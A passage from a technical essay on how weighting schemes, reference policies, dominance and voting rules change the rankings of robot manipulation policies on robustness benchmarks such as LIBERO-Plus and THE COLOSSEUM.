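LIBERO-Plus reports the pooled mean. Weighting the factors equally instead raises the scores of all eleven policies in its main table by 0.6 to 2.9 points but doesn't change their order. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, rises from 69.6% to 71.4%. Most policies do well on lighting and background. Because of how Fei and colleagues selected tasks, these two factors make up 22% of the pool, compared with 29% under equal weights.

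The choice of weights affects the ranking once newer policies are added to the table. In *CASD*, Ding, Li and Wang (2026) trained a module that predicts which stages of a task the next movements will cover, and added it to Fast-WAM, a world action model. They give the formula for the pooled success rate and point out that it differs from the mean of the seven factor percentages. The basic version of their policy succeeds in 57.2% of all episodes, 1.4 points more than OpenVLA-OFT_w, but with equal weights it scores 58.3% and OpenVLA-OFT_w 58.5%. The order reverses mostly because of the background factor, which has the smallest share of the pooled episodes. OpenVLA-OFT_w reaches 93.6% on that factor and the Fast-WAM version 54.5%.

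One run can therefore have several overall success rates. The Joint version of Fast-WAM with the new module succeeded in 7,238 of 10,030 episodes, or 72.2%. Ding and colleagues also mention a summary by task suite that gives 72.4%, and the equal-weight mean is 72.8%. These differences are about as large as many reported improvements, so a table that mixes the formulas can change the order of policies with similar scores.

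### Weights from the list of factors

When all factors have equal weight, the total weight of each kind of change depends on how many factors the designers divide it into. Of the 14 factors in THE COLOSSEUM, eight change colours, textures or light and one moves the cameras, so in a plain mean over factors, appearance has 57% of the weight and camera pose has 7%. A policy that relies heavily on colour can lose points under all eight appearance factors for the same reason.

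One remedy is to group related factors. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022), a framework for combining the results of several tests, has an option that gives each group of tests the same total weight, regardless of size. But someone still has to define the groups. Under the four categories that Pumacay and colleagues use, the camera is one of six background factors, so its weight falls further.

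| Weights in THE COLOSSEUM | Colour, texture and light (8 factors) | Object size (2) | Distractors (1) | Camera (1) | Friction and mass (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all 14 factors | 57.1% | 14.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Equal for the four published categories | 50.0% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 25.0% |
| Equal for the five columns of this table | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

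The mean over factors also weights episodes unequally. Changed friction has 100 episodes and a moved camera has 500, so with equal factor weights, one friction episode counts as much as five camera episodes.

In LIBERO-Plus, giving equal weight to each sub-type of perturbation instead of each factor can reverse the order of two policies. The appendix describes 20 sub-types (the main text counts 21). Five are kinds of sensor noise, and only one is a changed starting pose, so sensor noise would have 25% of the total weight and the starting pose 5%. π0 would then score 63.0% and OpenVLA-OFT_w 58.3%, although OpenVLA-OFT_w leads by 2.4 points when the seven factors have equal weight. This calculation uses each factor's published success rate for all its sub-types, which is a reasonable approximation because Fei and colleagues balanced the tasks across sub-types.

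### A reversal caused by one weight

When OpenVLA-OFT_w is compared with π0, the weight on a single factor can determine which one ranks higher. Let $d_f$ be OpenVLA-OFT_w's success rate on factor $f$ minus π0's.

| Factor | OpenVLA-OFT_w | π0 | Difference $d_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 10.4 | 13.8 | −3.4 |
| Robot | 38.7 | 6.0 | +32.7 |
| Language | 70.5 | 58.8 | +11.7 |
| Light | 76.8 | 85.0 | −8.2 |
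| Background | 93.6 | 81.4 | +12.2 |
| Noise | 49.9 | 79.0 | −29.1 |
| Layout | 69.9 | 68.9 | +1.0 |
| Equal-weight mean | 58.5 | 56.1 | +2.4 |

Suppose the robot's starting pose has weight $w$ and the other six factors share the rest equally. Their differences add up to −15.8, an average of −2.63 points. OpenVLA-OFT_w's lead is then

$$\Delta(w) = 32.7\,w - 2.63\,(1-w),$$

which is zero at

$$w^{*} = \frac{2.63}{32.7 + 2.63} \approx 7.45\%.$$

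OpenVLA-OFT_w ranks above π0 if the starting pose has more than 7.45% of the weight. With equal weights, it ranks higher, because the starting pose then has 14.3%. The threshold is uncertain because the six-factor average has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Moving that average by one standard error in either direction puts the threshold at 5.8% or 9.1%. The threshold also depends on how the other factors share the remaining weight, and it rises to 9.4% if they share it in proportion to their task counts.

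Giving more weight to sensor noise can also reverse the order. If the other factors share the remaining weight equally, π0 ranks first when sensor noise has more than 20.9% of the total. The smallest change that reverses the order moves 3.9 percentage points of weight from the starting pose to sensor noise.

The ranking of newer policies is just as sensitive to the weights. VLANeXt and ABot-M0.5 both have a pooled score of 83.7% on LIBERO-Plus, but VLANeXt is about 20 points better with a moved camera and ABot-M0.5 is about 22 points better with a changed starting pose. ABot-M0.5 leads by 0.4 points with equal weights, and VLANeXt leads when the camera has more than 16% of the weight. This comparison assumes that VLANeXt's published camera success rate is correct, but that rate is 26 points higher than the one Higham and colleagues measured.

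### A reversal caused by the reference policy

ImageNet-C's mean corruption error (mCE) weights each corruption in inverse proportion to a reference model's error on it. The mCE values below are calculated from the published success rates for each LIBERO-Plus factor, with failure rates as the errors. A lower mCE is better.

| Policy | Equal-weight mean success | mCE, OpenVLA as reference | mCE, π0 as reference |
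|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT trained on perturbed scenes | 80.7 | 22.4 | 43.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 71.4 | 32.6 | 68.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | 70.2 | 34.1 | 73.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_m | 69.9 | 34.5 | 68.6 |
| π0-FAST | 62.5 | 44.5 | 109.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w | 58.5 | 46.9 | 109.3 |
| π0 | 56.1 | 50.1 | 100.0 |
| UniVLA | 45.8 | 63.6 | 164.0 |

RIPT-VLA ranks above OpenVLA-OFT_m when OpenVLA is the reference policy (34.1 against 34.5, where lower is better) and below it when π0 is (73.0 against 68.6). Each factor's weight is inversely proportional to the reference policy's failure rate on that factor. OpenVLA fails at least 65% of the time on every factor, so its weights are nearly equal, at 12.1% for the starting pose and 12.7% for lighting. π0 fails in 94% of episodes with a changed starting pose and in 15% of those with changed lighting, so the starting pose gets 4.3% of the weight and lighting gets 27.0%.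 RIPT-VLA is 9.5 points better than OpenVLA-OFT_m on the starting pose and 4.3 points worse on lighting, so weighting by π0's failure rates helps OpenVLA-OFT_m.

With OpenVLA as the reference, RIPT-VLA leads OpenVLA-OFT_m by only about 0.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With π0 as the reference, OpenVLA-OFT_m leads by about two standard errors, assuming that the weights are fixed and the two sets of results are independent. Any of the eleven policies in Fei and colleagues' table could serve as the reference. RIPT-VLA leads with four of them (OpenVLA, NORA, WorldVLA and OpenVLA-OFT_w), and OpenVLA-OFT_m leads with the other seven, including RIPT-VLA itself.

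A policy has an advantage under mCE when it is the reference. In the table, π0 rises from seventh place to fifth in the last column, passing π0-FAST, which succeeds 6.3 points more often on average. The reason is clearest for a rival that has the same seven failure rates as the reference, but on different factors. The product of the seven ratios is exactly one, and an arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, so the rival's mCE is at least 100, which is the reference's own score. Unless the rates match factor by factor, the rival's mCE is above 100, and it looks worse than the reference even though its average failure rate is the same.

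The effect is larger when the reference policy is strong. If the reference were the policy that Fei and colleagues trained on perturbed scenes, lighting would count 13.7 times as much as the starting pose, on which that policy still fails 69.7% of the time. Current policies make poor references because they succeed in more than 95% of episodes under some factors.

Even when a rule picks the reference, the order of two policies can depend on which others are in the comparison. Saxena and colleagues used the model with the lowest clean accuracy as the reference for VLM-RobustBench. Among the LIBERO-Plus policies other than OpenVLA and WorldVLA, this rule selects π0-FAST, and OpenVLA-OFT_m beats RIPT-VLA by 74.4 to 76.3. If WorldVLA is added, it becomes the reference and RIPT-VLA beats OpenVLA-OFT_m by 40.1 to 40.6, although WorldVLA has a total of only 25.0% and is not a contender for best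 policy.

Taking the geometric mean of the error ratios removes the reference policy's effect on the ranking, because the reference's errors then multiply every policy's score by the same constant. The geometric mean of the failure rates is 22.5% for OpenVLA-OFT_m and 24.0% for RIPT-VLA, so OpenVLA-OFT_m ranks higher with any reference. But the geometric mean has its own bias, because it treats a fall in failures from 10% to 5% as equal to a fall from 80% to 40%, although the second prevents eight times as many failures. A policy that never fails on one factor also gets a perfect overall score.

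### Orders that no weights can reverse

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every factor and better on at least one. No weighted average with nonnegative weights can then rank the dominated policy higher. In the LIBERO-Plus table, OpenVLA-OFT dominates RIPT-VLA, with a lead that ranges from zero on layout to 2.3 points on noise, so it ranks at least as high under any such weights and with any reference policy. If neither policy dominates, either can rank higher, because all the weight could go on a factor where it does better.

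The eight policies in the table above form 28 pairs, and one policy dominates the other in only four of them. Three of these pairs involve the policy trained on perturbed scenes, which dominates OpenVLA-OFT_m, π0-FAST and π0. Adding factors can reduce the number of such pairs but not increase it, because the dominated policy may do better on a new factor.

The ranking also depends on how success is normalised. In THE COLOSSEUM, RVT succeeds more often than PerAct with a moved camera (42.2% to 36.3%) but less often with distractor objects (18.8% to 27.1%). RVT's weighted average over these two factors is higher if the camera gets more than 58% of the weight. The leaderboard uses percentage change from clean success, and by that measure PerAct does better on both factors, so no weights could put RVT ahead. Dividing by each policy's own clean success can create or remove cases where one policy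 is better on every factor, while dividing by a reference policy's errors leaves those cases unchanged.

*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) ranks algorithms for training neural networks by dominance alone. It compares them on final performance and speed, and leaves two algorithms unranked relative to each other if each is better on one criterion. Applied to LIBERO-Plus, this method would leave 24 of 28 pairs of policies undecided. That ranking would accurately reflect the rates without weights, but it would not be enough to choose a policy.

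More useful is a map of the weights under which each policy leads. Policy $A$ ranks first for all weights that satisfy

$$\sum_f w_f\,(s_{A,f} - s_{B,f}) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other policy } B.$$

Each condition divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary, so the region where $A$ leads is convex. A linear program can check whether this region is empty, which would mean that $A$ never ranks first. With seven factors, the region has six dimensions and is hard to draw. A simpler approach is to raise one weight at a time and split the remaining weight equally among the other factors. The table shows the results for OpenVLA-OFT, which ranks first with equal weights among the seven policies not trained on perturbed scenes.

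| Factor whose weight rises from 14.3% | OpenVLA-OFT loses first place at | New leader |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 37.7% | OpenVLA-OFT_m |
| Noise | 44.2% | OpenVLA-OFT_m |
| Language | 57.1% | OpenVLA-OFT_m |
| Camera | 57.7% | π0-FAST |
| Robot | 69.3% | UniVLA |
| Background | 98.0% | OpenVLA-OFT_w |
| Layout | Never | – |

Increasing the weight of a single factor would displace OpenVLA-OFT from first place only if that factor received more than two and a half times its equal share. Sixth place is much less secure, since moving 3.9 points of weight changes which policy holds it.

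### How to report the stability of a ranking

A ranking can change because testers choose different weights or because they run different episodes. These two kinds of uncertainty are independent, so a benchmark needs to report both. The table shows both for four pairs of policies, with the policy that leads under equal weights listed first.

| Pair | Lead in points | Smallest shift of weight that reverses the order | Share of all weightings that favour the first policy | Chance that its lead survives resampling |
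|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA | 1.2 | None | 100% | 98% |
| OpenVLA-OFT and π0-FAST | 8.9 | 32 points | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w and π0 | 2.4 | 3.9 points | 66% | Over 99.9% |
| RIPT-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT_m | 0.3 | 2.3 points | 54% | 73% |

The fourth column treats every possible set of weights as equally likely. If the differences $d_f$ are all distinct, the share that favours the first policy is

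$$\sum_{f:\,d_f>0}\ \prod_{g\ne f} \frac{d_f}{d_f - d_g}.$$

Treating all weightings as equally likely is an assumption, and an application may rule out most of them. The last column uses a normal approximation with equal weights. It assumes that episodes are independent, so it understates the uncertainty.

OpenVLA-OFT_w leads π0 by more than four standard errors, so more episodes would almost certainly confirm the lead. But π0 ranks higher under a third of the possible weightings, so choosing between the two policies requires a decision about the weights. Both the weights and the sample are too uncertain to rank RIPT-VLA against OpenVLA-OFT_m.

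Testers who have the individual results can replace the normal approximation with a bootstrap. They draw tasks at random with replacement, keeping variants of the same original task together, and use the same draw for every policy. They then recalculate the factor rates and the ranking, and repeat the whole procedure several thousand times. This gives an interval of ranks for each policy, such as "second to fourth in 95% of samples", and the share of samples in which each pair keeps its order. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applied a paired bootstrap to language models ranked by accuracy, speed and length of output. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. The winner is usually more stable than the full order, as in the LIBERO-Plus table.

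Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two complete rankings. If $C$ pairs have the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs have opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Equal weights and pooled weights rank the eight LIBERO-Plus policies identically, so tau is 1. Equal weights and mCE with π0 as the reference order four of the 28 pairs differently, so tau is $(24-4)/28 = 0.71$. Tau counts every swap equally, regardless of how much the two policies differ or where they rank, so it is best to report the pairs that changed along with it.

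### Voting on factors instead of averaging

A benchmark can treat each factor as a voter that ranks the policies, and combine these rankings instead of averaging success rates. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision, covers ways to combine rankings. Rankings need no common unit, so a benchmark could combine rankings by success rate with rankings by completion time.

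The simplest rule is pairwise majority, in which one policy beats another if it does better on more factors. This rule gives a consistent ranking of the eight policies with all seven LIBERO-Plus factors, but would not with only three of them.

| Success rate, % | Camera | Robot | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 65.1 | 21.6 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w | 10.4 | 38.7 | 76.8 |

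π0-FAST beats π0 on camera and robot, π0 beats OpenVLA-OFT_w on camera and light, and OpenVLA-OFT_w beats π0-FAST on robot and light. Each policy beats one of the others by two factors to one, so the majority vote produces a circle and no winner. The mean has no such problem and puts π0-FAST first with 53.3%.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids all difficulties of this kind. With at least three alternatives and two voters, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking and also meet three conditions:

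- If every voter prefers $A$ to $B$, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of $A$ and $B$ depends only on how the voters rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single voter always decides the result.

Pairwise majority meets the three conditions but can produce circles. The Borda rule avoids circles by giving each policy one point for every rival it beats on each factor, but it violates independence. In the LIBERO-Plus table, with half a point for a tie, OpenVLA-OFT_m has 27 points and RIPT-VLA has 26.5. Removing OpenVLA-OFT from the eight policies puts RIPT-VLA ahead by 26 to 24, although the results of both policies are unchanged. OpenVLA-OFT_m loses the three points it had earned by beating OpenVLA-OFT on three factors, while RIPT-VLA loses only the half point it had earned from a tie with OpenVLA-OFT on one factor.

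Rofin and colleagues measured this effect for several rules on GLUE, a set of language tests with results for 30 systems. They began with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often the order of the first two changed. It changed an average of 8.0 times under the Borda rule, 2.8 times under the Copeland rule and never under the ordinary mean. The Copeland rule, which ranks systems by majority wins minus majority losses, left six systems tied, while the Borda rule left none. Human performance moved up by as many as 13 places, depending on the rule.

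Gordienko and colleagues ask when majority voting works after all. Arrow's theorem requires a rule that can handle every possible set of rankings, but real tests produce only some of them. They study three patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking:

- **Single-peaked rankings:** it is possible to arrange the models in a line so that each voter has a favourite position and likes models less the further they are from it. Model size is one possible line, with speed favouring small models and accuracy larger ones.
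- **Group-separable rankings:** every set of three or more models splits into two groups that each voter keeps apart, with one group entirely above the other, though voters may disagree about which is on top.
- **Distance-restricted rankings:** any two voters disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

The guarantee for the first two patterns requires an odd number of voters. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on 57 subjects of MMLU, a language-model exam. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of all cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The rate was 80.8% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, and 100% with three versions of accuracy, which nearly always agree.

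The three policies in the table above fit none of the patterns. Each ranks last on one factor and in the middle on another, and any two factors disagree about two pairs. But with all seven factors, the majority ranking of the eight policies has no circles. The patterns therefore rule out circles, but a ranking can be free of circles without them, as Gordienko and colleagues also stress. If none of the patterns holds, they recommend checking for circles directly, then looking for a model that beats every other. If there is none, they suggest reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Benchmarks with an even number of factors, such as the 14 in THE COLOSSEUM or the 22 perturbations in LIBERO-MOR, can also produce ties.

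Voting ignores the size of the differences in success rate. OpenVLA-OFT_w beats π0-FAST by five factors to two, although π0-FAST's success rate is about four points higher on average and 55 points higher with a moved camera. π0 beats π0-FAST by four factors to three, and the deciding factor is layout, where the rates are 68.9% and 68.8%. The preprint and the conference version of LIBERO-Plus also differ by 0.1 points in π0's layout rate, so the gap that decides the vote is no larger than the discrepancy between the two versions.

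Arrow's theorem does not apply to a weighted mean of success rates, because the mean uses the sizes of the differences between policies as well as their order. With fixed weights, it always gives a consistent ranking, never places a policy below one it beats on every factor, and keeps the order of two policies when a third is added. But someone has to decide how many points on one factor are worth a point on another. That exchange rate is hard to justify between accuracy and running time, but it has a direct meaning between success rates, where a point is one more success in 100 attempts under that factor. Rank aggregation is therefore better suited to comparing success with speed or energy use than to comparing success rates across factors.

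### Equal weights, frequencies and costs

Equal weights are easy to reproduce and require no knowledge of where the robot will work. They are reasonable for a general leaderboard, where any other choice would favour some users over others. This argument depends on how well the factors are chosen, and it is strongest when the designers group related factors and give each group the same weight.

If the robot's workplace is known, it is natural to weight each factor by how often it occurs there. The weighted mean is then the expected success rate among perturbed episodes, provided that perturbations occur one at a time and are as severe as in the benchmark. A robot that returns to a fixed home position before each task almost never starts from an unfamiliar pose, so that factor gets a weight close to zero. With that factor left out and the other six weighted equally, π0 succeeds in 64.5% of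 episodes and OpenVLA-OFT_w in 61.9%, which reverses the published order.

Failures can also differ in cost. If factor $f$ occurs with frequency $q_f$ and a failure under it costs $c_f$, the expected cost per perturbed episode is

$$\sum_f q_f\, c_f\,(1 - s_f),$$

which ranks policies in the same order as a mean with weights proportional to $q_f c_f$. Suppose 5% of perturbed episodes involve a changed starting pose and the other six factors occur equally often. By frequency alone, π0 leads OpenVLA-OFT_w, because 5% is below the threshold of 7.45%. If a failure from a changed pose costs three times as much as the others, perhaps because the arm starts close to fragile equipment, its weight becomes $0.15/(0.15+0.95) = 13.6\%$, and OpenVLA-OFT_w leads. The formula assumes that all failures under one factor cost the same. A policy that never moves and one that knocks over a glass have the same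 success rate, so cost weights work best when testers also record how each attempt failed.

There is little evidence about how often each factor occurs in manipulation. In the closest experiment, Pumacay and colleagues set up a workbench, a dining table and a study table and identified which of their benchmark's factors each scene combined. They ran PerAct on a block-sliding task in each real scene and in a simulation with the same combination, with five trials of ten episodes. Success in the two settings was correlated, with an $R^2$ of 0.75 for the combination of distractors and changed object size, and 0.83 when light colour and table texture also changed. This suggests that the benchmark's factors can stand in for real scenes, but three scenes are too few to show how common each factor is.

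None of the five manipulation benchmarks compared earlier appears to estimate how often its factors occur in real workplaces, or to report how its ranking changes under other weights. The tests by Rofin and colleagues and by Gordienko and colleagues cover language, video and standard machine learning benchmarks. Companies that operate robot arms could collect the missing data without much difficulty by logging camera position, lighting and starting pose at the beginning of each task. The share of tasks in which each factor fell outside the training conditions would give the weights for that site.
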